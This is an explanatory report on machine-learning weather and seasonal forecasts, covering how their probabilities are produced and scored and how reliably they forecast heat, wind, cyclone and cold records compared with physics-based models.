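# When explanations of machine-learning seasonal and extreme-weather forecasts can be trusted for operational use

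## How a forecast becomes a warning, and what an explanation adds

Weather services forecast with two kinds of computer model. A physics-based model solves equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere and ocean. A machine-learning model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and applies those patterns to today's state. For forecasts some days ahead, machine-learning models now match or beat physics-based ones on many measures, and several weather services run them every day. But nobody can follow how they reach a forecast, because they compute it from millions of fitted numbers, hardly any of which correspond to something a meteorologist would recognise. Explanation methods estimate which inputs drove a given forecast, such as the pressure over France or the temperature of the sea. How far forecasters and warning services can trust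 these estimates depends on what they use them for.

### One heat warning, step by step

On Monday 22 June 2026 the Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, issued a red warning for extreme heat in parts of England and Wales for Wednesday and Thursday. According to Xinhua's *Britain issues rare red heat warning amid record-breaking heatwave* (2026), the forecast was 34 °C on Monday, 37 °C on Tuesday and at least 39 °C at the peak. The June record stood at 35.6 °C. British media said this was only the second red warning for heat.

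A warning like this begins with observations. The German weather service, DWD, takes in about eight terabytes of them a day, according to its *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026). They still leave gaps, so a centre cannot start a forecast model from them alone. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the usual remedy at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many European states run jointly. ECMWF combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast to estimate the complete state of the atmosphere at one moment. Meteorologists call this estimate the analysis. Repeating the process for past decades with one consistent system produces a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather. Most machine-learning forecast models learn from ECMWF's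 reanalysis, ERA5.

The forecast model carries the analysis forward in time. A forecast's lead time is the interval between when it is made and the time it is for. On that Monday, the lead time for the start of the peak was two days. Small errors in the analysis grow along the way, so centres run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread expresses the uncertainty. ECMWF's ensembles have 51 members. Physics-based ensembles often get their variety from small changes to the starting conditions, as *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) notes.

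Forecasters turn an ensemble into a probability by counting the members that pass a threshold. *Met Office expands Heat Dome warning as UK faces 38C* (Bennett, 2026), a news-site article and not an official bulletin, gave a 25% chance of passing 40 °C. If 13 of 51 members passed 40 °C, the probability would be about 25% before any statistical correction.

Up to this point the work runs on a schedule, and people shape it mainly through the system's design. From here they decide case by case. England has two early-warning systems for heat, which the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) describes in *What is the difference between weather health alerts and severe weather warnings* (2026). The Met Office issues the severe weather warnings, and its forecasters choose the colour. Their reasons for choosing red in June went beyond the temperature. Mark Sidaway, the deputy chief forecaster, expected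 health effects even among people who normally cope with heat, and warned that high humidity and a run of very warm nights would make it harder to recover from the heat of the day.

The Met Office and UKHSA jointly run the other system, the Heat-Health Alerts. According to the Met Office's *Heat-health Alert service*, when forecast temperatures reach set regional thresholds by day and night, the two bodies assess the likely effects and how probable they are. They then decide whether to issue an alert and whether it should be yellow, amber or red, so the threshold alone does not determine the colour. The German service also relies on human judgement, and its vice-president, Renate Hagedorn, said at the launch of its machine-learning model that human advice remains decisive in critical situations.

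Sidaway's reasons explain the warning, but not why a model forecast 39 °C rather than 35 °C. A forecaster who doubts the number, or who has two models that disagree, may well want to know. With a physics-based model, they can at least look for a mechanism in the simulated weather, since the equations describe heat, moisture and motion. A machine-learning model also produces simulated weather they can see on a map, but no one can look up the rule that produced it.

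### How the two kinds of model differ

Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, describe a machine-learning model compactly enough to show the whole idea. AIFS-SUBS is a version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Each step of one day follows this formula:

x̂ᵢ(t + 24 h) = x(t) + f( x(t), x(t − 24 h), zᵢ )

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, meaning the temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at every grid point. The function f is a neural network with about 230 million adjustable parameters. It uses the current state and the state a day earlier to estimate how much each variable will change over the next day. The term zᵢ is a set of random numbers, different for each ensemble member i, which makes the members diverge even when they start from the same conditions. The model then uses its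 output as the new current state and repeats the calculation. It reaches six weeks in 42 steps, whereas a model with six-hour steps would need 168.

Training adjusts the model's parameters until its forecast for the next day is close to that day in ERA5, using data from 1979 onwards. The researchers then trained the model further on three-day stretches so that it would cope with its own errors. The training procedure includes no equations of motion, so the model learned any physics it reproduces from regularities in the data.

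AIFS-SUBS is much faster than ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and uses about 200 times less energy for a 46-day forecast. Schloer and colleagues point out that the comparison is not quite like-for-like, because the IFS uses a much finer grid and 137 vertical levels, compared with 18 in AIFS-SUBS.

Early machine-learning models also tended to blur their forecasts. If a model is trained to minimize squared error and cannot tell whether a storm will pass north or south of a city, its safest forecast is a weak storm spread over both tracks. A sharp storm in the wrong place would be penalized twice, once where it is missing and once where it should not be. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) acknowledges this smoothing at longer lead times. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) warns that it can reduce accuracy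 for some kinds of extreme weather. AIFS-SUBS and ECMWF's other machine-learning ensembles are instead trained on a proper score, a measure of error that is best, on average, when the forecast gives the true probabilities. This rewards a spread of distinct, realistic outcomes over one blurred average.

Machine-learning weather models still depend on physics-based ones. They learn from reanalyses that physics-based models helped to make, and most start each forecast from a physics-based analysis. Daryl Kleist of NOAA, the United States weather and ocean agency, told CBS News that much of the gain in skill comes from that training data. This dependence can cause problems. While ECMWF was preparing the analysis upgrade that went live in May 2026, the new starting conditions were more accurate, but AIFS forecasts that began from them were significantly worse. ECMWF (2026) told its users that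 skill returned only after it retrained the model on the new analyses. The retrained version went into service on the same day as the upgrade. The centre is also testing a research prototype that forecasts directly from the last 30 hours of observations, without an analysis.

### Days, weeks and seasons

The skill of forecasts up to about two weeks ahead comes mainly from knowing the initial state of the atmosphere. For a seasonal forecast, the details of today's weather no longer matter, and any skill comes from conditions that change slowly, above all ocean temperatures.

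Forecasters call the range from two to six weeks ahead the "predictability desert". Snell (2026) explains in *AIFS-SUBS* that the atmosphere has by then lost most of the information from its starting state, while the influence of ocean and land is still weak. Useful forecasts at this range depend on particular events. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of heavy cloud and rain that moves eastward through the tropics over several weeks. Another is a sudden warming of the stratosphere over the pole, which can shift surface weather for weeks afterwards. Such events happen only a few times a year, so a model has few examples to learn from. For the same reason, Schloer and colleagues withheld five whole years, 2007 to 2011, from training to test their model.

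ECMWF's forecast for Christmas week 2026, started on 29 November, shows most of Europe about 1 °C milder than normal, and Snell cautions that this indicates a shift in the odds, not a precise forecast. Seasonal outlooks are coarser still. DWD's *Saisonale Klimavorhersage für März bis Juli 2026* (2026) forecasts three-month averages and sorts them into categories whose boundaries come from observations for 1991 to 2020, so it cannot support a red warning for a particular day. Health services can use the longer ranges to prepare. In summer, according to UKHSA's *Heat-Health Alerting system*, planners receive an outlook every Monday and Friday for the next 5 days, for days 6 to 15 and for days 16 to 30.

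A sensible explanation will therefore look different at each forecast range. An explanation of a two-day forecast should point to the weather just upstream. If an explanation of a three-month outlook did the same, a forecaster would have reason to be suspicious.

### Which centres run machine-learning models

As of late 2026, several large centres run machine-learning models operationally. Florian Pappenberger, then ECMWF's director of forecasts, said that "operational" means openly available and supported around the clock.

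ECMWF introduced a single-forecast version of the AIFS in February 2025 and an ensemble version that July. ECMWF (2026) announced second versions of both on 12 May 2026. The ensemble runs alongside the physics-based IFS and produces 51 forecasts out to 15 days, four times a day. The single-forecast model already supplies two early-warning systems, the European and global flood-awareness systems of the EU's Copernicus programme.

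NOAA has deployed a single-forecast model, an ensemble, and a combined ensemble that pools machine-learning and physics-based members. In initial tests the combined ensemble consistently beat either kind alone, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. The DWD put its model AICON into service on 2 March 2026 as a complement to its physics-based model. In Canada's system, operational since 26 May 2026 according to MSC GeoMet (2026), a machine-learning model steers the large-scale pattern of a physics-based forecast, while the smaller features that matter for heavy rain and severe storms develop under the usual equations. An explanation of a Canadian forecast therefore has to account for both models.

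The ensemble version of Fengqing, a model from China's National Meteorological Centre, entered national service in October 2026. IT之家's *我国首个全自主可控气象AI集合预报系统“风清”正式投入业务运行* (2026) reports that it outperforms ECMWF's latest machine-learning ensemble on several core measures. The Met Office is still working to bring its own model, FastNet, into operational use, so the June heat warning was not based on it.

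Nearly all of this concerns forecasts up to two weeks ahead. ECMWF began running AIFS-SUBS in real time only as an experiment, and its next seasonal system, SEAS6, is built on the physics-based IFS.

### Three claims an explanation may support

An explanation of a forecast, as researchers in this field use the word, is an account of which inputs drove the model's output.

Some models hardly need a separate explanation. If a formula forecasts Wednesday's maximum as a weighted sum of Monday's maximum and the pressure over France, anyone can read the weights. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no thresholds, is just as easy to read. *AI for Extreme Event Modeling and Understanding* (Camps-Valls, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2024) calls such models interpretable by design, but adds that they may do badly on complex problems and that researchers rarely use them for extreme events.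 A model with 230 million parameters can't be read this way, so it has to be explained after training (post hoc) by a separate procedure that probes it, for instance by altering inputs and watching the output. Unlike the formula's weights, which are the model itself, a post hoc explanation is an estimate about the model and can be wrong.

Camps-Valls and colleagues also assign the question "why" to explainable AI, "what if" to causal inference and "how certain" to methods that measure uncertainty. In practice, one coloured map is often used to answer all three. Suppose a model forecasts 39 °C for southern England, and an explanation method attributes most of the excess over a normal June day to the ground temperature in northern France two days earlier.

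A forecaster may read the explanation map as showing what the model used. If the map is accurate in this sense, cooler ground in the input should lower the forecast, and the forecaster can check this by changing the input and running the model again. The test requires no knowledge of the real atmosphere, and the explanation could pass it even if the forecast turned out badly wrong.

The map does not show that hot French ground is causing the English heat. Hot ground, dry soil, clear skies and high pressure tend to occur together, and a model can forecast well from any of them, even one that isn't the cause. The cause may also be missing from the model's inputs. Schloer and colleagues identify the memory of the land surface as a source of skill some weeks ahead, and a good part of that memory is soil moisture. AIFS-SUBS carries forward the temperature of the ground surface but not soil moisture,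 so drought might contribute a great deal to a heatwave without appearing in any list of the model's inputs. Establishing a cause requires an intervention, such as rerunning a physics-based model with wetter soil, or a careful causal argument from observations.

A warning service mainly needs to know whether a particular forecast deserves confidence, and an explanation is at best a hint. If it showed that a two-day forecast for Southampton depended heavily on a patch of sea near New Zealand, a forecaster would be right to look again. But a model can rely on sensible inputs and still forecast a peak three degrees too high. When ECMWF ran the AIFS from its upgraded analysis before retraining the model, the forecasts were worse even though the starting conditions were better. Better evidence comes from the spread of the ensemble and from the model's record, in particular how often the heat arrived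 when the model gave it a 25% chance.

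## Whether the forecast probabilities hold for seasons and for extremes

To check whether events that a model gives a 25% chance happen about 25% of the time, a forecaster has to compare many past forecasts with the weather that followed. One year provides thousands of comparisons for ordinary temperatures a few days ahead, but only a handful for three-month outlooks, and for record-breaking heat only as many as that year happened to bring. Warning services care most about these rare cases, and researchers still disagree about them. They disagree partly about the models, but also a good deal about how to score the forecasts.

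### How a model produces probabilities

The machine-learning models that first rivalled physics-based ones, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi, are deterministic, meaning they produce one forecast from each starting state. A centre can make an ensemble by running such a model from slightly different starting states. But Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that very small differences grow much more slowly in such a model than in a physics-based one. Newer models have randomness built in.

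GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, uses a method called diffusion. In training, its network learns to remove random noise added to real weather maps, given the weather shortly before. To forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a plausible map for the next time step remains. Different starting noise produces a different map, and each map becomes one member of the ensemble.

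Other models train directly on a proper score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The network receives random numbers along with the weather, as AIFS-SUBS does, and produces several members at once (four during training, in that case). For M members x̂₁ … x̂_M and an observed value x, the score is

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |x̂ⱼ − x| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σⱼ Σₗ |x̂ⱼ − x̂ₗ|

The first term is the average distance between the members and what happened. The second is half the average distance between one member and another, and it improves the model's score. If the members are identical, the second term is zero. If they are scattered far too widely, the first term worsens the score more than the second improves it.

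FGN, which Google DeepMind runs as WeatherNext 2, is also trained on this score. It combines four separately trained networks, each of which generates further ensemble members through random perturbations (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 2026). Networks trained on the same data from different random starting values tend to agree where the data were plentiful and differ where they were sparse, so their disagreement is a rough measure of what the model has not learned.

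None of these methods guarantees good probabilities. A network can spread its ensemble members well on ordinary days but badly on rare ones, because rare days hardly affect the average score that training minimizes.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecast that gives every June day the same chance of passing 30 °C, equal to the long-run frequency, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which days are more likely to be hot. A useful forecast must also be sharp, meaning that its probabilities move well away from the long-run frequency when the weather justifies it. Proper scores measure both calibration and sharpness.

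*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the scores with a normal forecast distribution that has a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. The record is one standard deviation below the mean, so the chance of breaking it is Φ(1), or about 84%, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the record falls, the score is (0.841 − 1)² = 0.025, and if it stands, the score is 0.841² = 0.708. If the true chance is 84%, the expected score is 0.841 × 0.025 + 0.159 × 0.708 = 0.134. A forecaster who believed 84% but reported 99% would score almost zero if the record fell and 0.980 if it stood, for an expected score of 0.156. The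 Brier score is called proper because exaggerating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score covers only one threshold. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most z, and the second term is 1 if the observed value x is at most z and 0 otherwise. The result is in degrees, and for a forecast with a single value it equals the ordinary absolute error. To concentrate on extremes, researchers integrate only over thresholds above a chosen level, here 40 °C, and call the result the threshold-weighted CRPS. Suppose the temperature then reaches 43 °C in one case and 38 °C in another. The scores are:

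| Score for the same forecast | Observed 43 °C | Observed 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for passing 40 °C | 0.025 | 0.708 |
| CRPS | 1.45 °C | 2.44 °C |
| CRPS above 40 °C only | 1.45 °C | 0.60 °C |

When the temperature reaches 43 °C, the Brier score is excellent even though the forecast mean was two degrees too low, because the score depends only on the forecast probability of exceeding 40 °C and whether that happened. The CRPS does penalize the two-degree error. In the last row, the false alarm scores 0.60 °C, and it would score the same if the observed temperature were 39 °C or 20 °C, because the threshold-weighted score ignores differences below the record.

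Scoring forecasts only on the days when a record fell is a mistake, and it is central to the dispute over extremes. A forecaster who predicted a record with certainty every day would get a perfect Brier score on the record days, and the false alarms would not be counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The remedy is to fix the threshold in advance and score every day.

A proper score can improve even while the probabilities for extremes are wrong, so researchers check tail calibration separately. The simplest check adds up the forecast probabilities of a record over many cases and compares the total with the number of records that occurred. If the probabilities add up to 100 records and 148 occur, the model's probabilities for records are too low overall. A match is weaker evidence that the probabilities are right because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues warn, probabilities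 that are too high in one place can offset those that are too low in another.

### Two weeks to a season ahead

Suppose a model gives a hot summer a 30% chance in each of 20 years. If that probability is right, about six of those summers should be hot, but luck alone could easily produce anywhere from two to ten. If the true probability were 15% or 45%, the count would usually still fall in that range. Adding grid cells helps much less than their number suggests, because neighbouring cells tend to have hot summers in the same years.

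Machine-learning models are also harder to verify, because the years used to train them can't test them fairly. Researchers typically verify forecasts at this range over around twenty years. Schloer and colleagues used only the five years they had withheld from AIFS-SUBS, 2007 to 2011, which they chose partly because the period included both El Niño and La Niña and several stratospheric warmings. But the model trained on years before and after this period, so it may have learned the climate trend from both sides.

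Over those five years, AIFS-SUBS performed about as well as the physics-based IFS from week three onwards for most variables in the Northern Hemisphere. In the tropics it did better in the first two weeks and about as well after that, except that its surface temperatures were notably worse in weeks five and six. Its largest gain was on the Madden–Julian Oscillation, whose cloud component it forecast usefully out to 33 days, against 25 for the IFS. The difference is statistically significant within the sample, but the researchers caution that five years include few independent episodes.

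Stratospheric warmings were rarer still, with four in the whole period. For the one in January 2009, half of the AIFS-SUBS members forecast the breakdown of the polar vortex and none of the IFS members did. This is impressive, but it is one event. To get a larger sample, Schloer and colleagues counted every warming in the forecasts, whether or not it really happened, and found 112 in AIFS-SUBS and 98 in the IFS. In each model, about half had a strong effect on surface weather. AIFS-SUBS evidently produces such events at a realistic rate, but four observed cases are too few to show whether it produces them in the right winters.

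A model that forecasts in real time cannot have been trained on the weather it is predicting. In 2025 ECMWF started the AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams submit global forecasts every week for temperature, rainfall and pressure, averaged over days 19 to 25 (week three) and days 26 to 32 (week four). Teams give probabilities for five categories, each of which occurred 20% of the time in the past. The organisers score the forecasts with the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), which adds up the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities and compares the sum with that of a reference forecast giving 20% to every category. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

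An example shows what these small scores correspond to. A forecast that leans warm might give probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% from the coldest category to the warmest. If the warmest category occurs, the forecast's squared errors sum to 0.765, against 1.2 for the reference forecast, and the RPSS is 0.36. If the coldest occurs, the sum is 1.765 and the RPSS is −0.47. If the five probabilities are exactly right, the long-run RPSS is about 0.08.

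Real systems score in this range. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, after the centre's usual bias correction, scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature from 2016 to 2024. Explaining a week-four forecast therefore usually means explaining why the probability moved from 20% to about 30%.

Guan and colleagues built a correction that learns from a model's past errors. It turns the ensemble into category probabilities, adjusts them in two separate ways, and averages the results. One adjustment removes errors typical of the place and date, and the other blends in recent observations and the long-run average. The researchers retrained the correction for each day of the test, using only data that would have existed at the time. It improved the temperature scores of the ECMWF ensemble by 26 to 37%.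 Applied to AIFS-SUBS in 2025, it raised the average score from 0.03 to about 0.06.

They then entered the competition with a combination of two corrected systems under the name MicroDuet. In the first season, September to November 2025, it came first for every variable at both lead times, ahead of 34 other teams and the physics-based models of six forecasting centres. The gap was widest for rainfall, where MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07 and all six centres' models scored below zero. It won again at both lead times from December to February. The competition results agree with the nine-year test, but the test deserves more weight because a season of the competition is only about 13 weekly forecasts.

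To forecast extremes at this range, Guan and colleagues trained the correction on finer categories and tested whether it could forecast weeks hotter than 95% of past ones. ECMWF's corrected ensemble had a Brier skill score of 0.07 in week three, meaning that its Brier score was 7% better than the reference forecast's. The new correction raised the skill score by half, to roughly 0.11. A health service could use forecasts with this much skill to check staffing, but hardly to issue a warning.

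A version of AIFS-SUBS trained only on ERA5 also took part, with 200 members. Over 29 weeks, its average score was slightly better than that of the IFS, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. The IFS did best on temperature, the variable that matters for heat, while AIFS-SUBS was significantly better on rainfall in week three.

At longer ranges, mountain snow is one of the best sources of predictability. In *Probabilistic seasonal streamflow forecasting across California's snow-fed basins through agentic discovery*, Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider (2026) had AI agents search for a model, Flowracle, that forecasts spring and summer runoff. They compared it with California's official Bulletin 120 forecasts for 2021 to 2025. Runoff should fall below a forecast's 10% level one time in ten. It fell below the official level 22.2% of the time and below Flowracle's level 16.4% of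 the time, which is better but still too high. Flowracle's errors, measured across the forecast distribution, were lower than Bulletin 120's by 36% for forecasts issued in February, 18% for March and 27% for April.

The calibration figures come from 225 pairs of forecast and outcome, covering 15 river basins and three issue dates in each of five years, so the evidence is effectively five winters. Those winters included a drought drier than any year in the training record and the largest April snowpack in more than seventy years, which made them a harder test than most five-year periods would be.

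### Storms and records beyond the training data

Besides sample size, extreme events raise the worry that a model trained on past weather may be unable to forecast anything more extreme than the weather in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained FourCastNet, a deterministic model, after removing from its training data every moment when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excludes cyclones of roughly Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained versions on all the data and versions with the same amount of data removed at random. They trained each version five times from different random starting values and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

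The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, if somewhat too weak. The versions trained without them failed, producing storms that hardly ever deepened past 980 hPa, whereas a Category 5 storm lies below 970 hPa. When the researchers started the model from a storm that was already strong, it forecast weakening towards the intensities in its training data. Every ensemble member forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken in 2023, when its winds rose by 140 km/h in a day.

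The versions trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks as well as the others did, so a warning service would not see the problem in the usual scores. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still forecast some very strong storms there, apparently because it had learned how such storms behave from the other ocean. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help it forecast strong cyclones, presumably because those systems work differently.

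This is a clean experiment on one model. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several models on real records. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then listed every later value beyond those extremes. In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

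Across all weather, most of the machine-learning models had smaller errors than HRES. For records, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, most clearly in the first five days. The machine-learning models forecast too few records. Their forecasts of heat records were also too cool, and the underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was exceeded, as if the models had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in their training data. Results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar problems, since they learn from the same reanalysis. The lead researchers told Physics World (2026) that they are testing this.

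### Why squared error flattens a forecast

That pattern may reflect a soft ceiling, but it could also arise without one. Suppose that two days ahead there is a 25% chance of 42 °C, if hot air arrives in time, and a 75% chance of 36 °C, if a front gets there first. A deterministic model trained on squared error hedges between these outcomes, just as it does between two possible storm tracks. Forecasting 42 °C would give an average squared error of 0.75 × 6² = 27, and forecasting 36 °C would give 0.25 × 6² = 9. Forecasting the mean, 37.5 °C, gives the lowest possible value, 6.75. If the record is 40 °C, the model would never forecast a record in this situation, though one would be set a quarter of the time. The chance of hot air raises the forecast by 1.5 °C, but a single forecast temperature doesn't show the 25% chance of a record.

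The same holds whenever the outcome is uncertain. The expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, so forecasting the mean always gives the lowest expected error. The mean varies less than the weather does.

Selecting only the record days makes the shortfall look worse. In the earlier example, with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the mean forecast is right on average over all such days. But it is on average 0.3 °C too low on days that pass 40 °C, 1.5 °C too low on days that pass 42 °C, and 2.4 °C too low on days that pass 43 °C. Although the forecast is perfect by construction, its average error grows as the outcomes get more extreme, much as the errors did in Zhang and colleagues' test.

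Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, found the flattening in six deterministic models at lead times of 10 to 15 days. FuXi had the smallest errors over all weather, 8% below those of a forecast of the average climate, but its error rose by 30% during heatwaves. It uses a separately trained network for days 11 to 15, and its maps became abruptly smoother at the changeover. The physics-based IFS caught a larger share of the hot days than any of the six models.

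Zhang and colleagues tried to allow for the forecaster's dilemma. They also selected cases by what the models had forecast, and they shifted each forecast up or down by multiples of its standard deviation to see how well it separated record days from others. HRES still performed better. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes a more flexible adjustment, which converts every single-valued forecast into a full probability distribution in the same way for all models. After this adjustment, GraphCast and FuXi generally gave more information about extremes than HRES, even at record thresholds. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, the study uses the same data for fitting the adjustment and for scoring, so a service shouldn't expect the full gain on next year's records. The results still suggest that much of the information was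 already in the deterministic forecasts.

### What probabilistic models do with records

Two studies from October 2026 examined this question for models that forecast a whole distribution. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared the operational version of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with the IFS ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely use raw output. The table gives their results for heat records. The Brier scores and ratios are for forecasts three days ahead.

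| Forecast system | Records above every ensemble member | Observed records per forecast record | Brier score improvement over the raw IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| IFS ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast, operational | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The first column is the most likely to alarm a forecaster because no IFS member had reached the observed temperature in roughly four out of ten cases when a heat record fell in 2022. On 19 July 2022, when London passed its previous record, the IFS ensemble settled below the observed temperature as the day approached, and all its members were too cool at 36 and 12 hours ahead. The machine-learning models, especially GenCast, continued to assign substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value, although their forecasts for Brussels were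 at first too hot.

That column counts only days with records, though, so an ensemble that ran too hot would score well on it (the forecaster's dilemma). The corrected IFS, for example, misses as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it forecasts too many, and only 72 occur for every 100 its forecasts lead one to expect. The other two columns are stronger evidence because they count every day, and the machine-learning models are ahead in both. For 2022, a forecaster had better grounds to trust WeatherNext 2 than the raw IFS on the chance of a heat record a few days ahead.

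Wessel and colleagues also use the IFS's own ensemble to reinterpret the earlier test. On record days, HRES forecasts were higher than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases and had much smaller errors. This gap doesn't show that the IFS ensemble can't represent physics. HRES is one possible course of the weather, so it may overshoot or miss, while averaging pulls the ensemble mean towards the middle. A deterministic machine-learning model trained on squared error is like the ensemble mean, so the same reasoning applies to it.

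Van Velthoven and colleagues scored four machine-learning ensembles on record-breaking temperature and wind in 2022, two to ten days ahead. They measured each new record by how far it exceeded the old one, in units of the local year-to-year variability. Two days ahead, the threshold-weighted CRPS for heat was 18 to 34% better than the IFS ensemble's at the old record, and 55 to 62% better at two units beyond it. Ten days ahead, the advantage at the old record was only 2 to 10%.

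About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the previous heat record came from days on which no record fell, because it assigned less probability to records that didn't happen. On days when records did fall, its full forecast distribution was 3% worse than that of the IFS, and at two units beyond the record it was 18% worse. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, since people stop heeding warnings that fail, but these results offer little evidence that WeatherNext 2 would help a service mainly worried about missing a heatwave. The results for cold records were better. At two units beyond the record, all four machine-learning ensembles did better than the IFS on days when the extreme cold occurred.

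The advantage was weaker for wind. Three of the four models beat the IFS at the old record. For winds far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast, a simpler model from an academic group, still beat the IFS two days ahead but were about 5% worse at ten days. Only ArchesWeatherGen, which forecasts an average first and then generates the variations around it, was ahead at every lead time, however far the wind exceeded the record. The fourth model, a small version of GenCast with a coarser grid, was worse than the IFS on wind in every comparison. Performance on extremes therefore varies too much between hazards and between models for a single verdict.

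The evidence on tropical cyclones is mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues tested probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. WeatherNext 2 (research name FGN) gave the observed position a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. It also located the strongest winds more accurately. But both it and the operational GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the analysis, and the spread of the ensembles was not well calibrated. The models may underestimate these winds partly because ERA5, on which they first trained, does so too, and later training on sharper ECMWF analyses did not remove the bias.

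So a forecaster could reasonably rely on such a model for where a cyclone will make landfall and still want a physics-based forecast of how strong its winds will be. Chalumeau and colleagues started from storms that had actually formed, so their results don't show how often the models forecast cyclones that never form.

### Which data count as the truth

Researchers usually verify forecasts against an analysis or a reanalysis, because models forecast averages over grid cells, which thermometers don't measure. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, and Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5. The choice makes little difference for average weather but a large one for records. Using the same thresholds for both datasets, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two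 datasets differ most over mountains and along coasts.

The ranking of the models depends on the data used to score them. Against the operational analysis, WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast clearly beat the IFS. Against ERA5 they were closer to the IFS, which had the better Brier score for record-breaking events three days ahead. An older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, was the worst model against the operational analysis but clearly beat the IFS against ERA5. A machine-learning model learns the quirks of its training data along with the weather, so scoring it against the same dataset also gives it credit for reproducing those quirks.

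Van Velthoven and colleagues found similar reversals. Two days ahead, all four of their models had smaller overall temperature errors than the IFS when judged against ERA5. When judged against the operational analysis, three of them had errors 43 to 61% larger than the IFS's. The exception was WeatherNext 2, which had trained on the operational analysis. The heat advantage for the deepest records mostly survived the switch. They also repeated the test of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on temperature records in 2020, in which Zhang and colleagues had judged each side mainly against its own data. The machine-learning models did better when judged against ERA5, and HRES did better when judged against its own analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, so that part of the original finding holds up better.

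The choice of reference data also affects calibration. Measured against the operational analysis, the raw IFS underestimated the probability of heat records. Measured against ERA5, its probability of heat two units beyond the record was about eight times too high. The IFS has a slightly different climate from ERA5, which alone can make it cross ERA5-defined thresholds too often. This mismatch may explain some of the machine-learning advantage far beyond the record.

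Weather stations provide a more independent test, because none of the models trained on them directly. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 again beat the IFS on heat records, by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days, when most of the forecasts were for daytime. But the share of records hotter than every ensemble member rose to 50–52% for the machine-learning models and 62–63% for the IFS. The forecast for a grid cell some 25 km across tends to be cooler than the hottest spot inside it. A warning service that needs the temperature in a particular city therefore can't rely on calibration figures for grid cells. It has to correct the forecast to local stations and check the probabilities again there.

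### What one test year cannot show

Both studies of probabilistic heat forecasts used 2022, largely because few archives of such forecasts exist. Their results agree for that year but can't show whether another year would look different. The hundreds of thousands of records are counted by grid cell and hour, so they represent far fewer separate events. A single heatwave that broke records all over France at midday on four consecutive days would add about 4,000 records, all with the same cause. At two units beyond the old record, Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 heat cases, on a coarser grid, and some of those may belong to the same heatwave.

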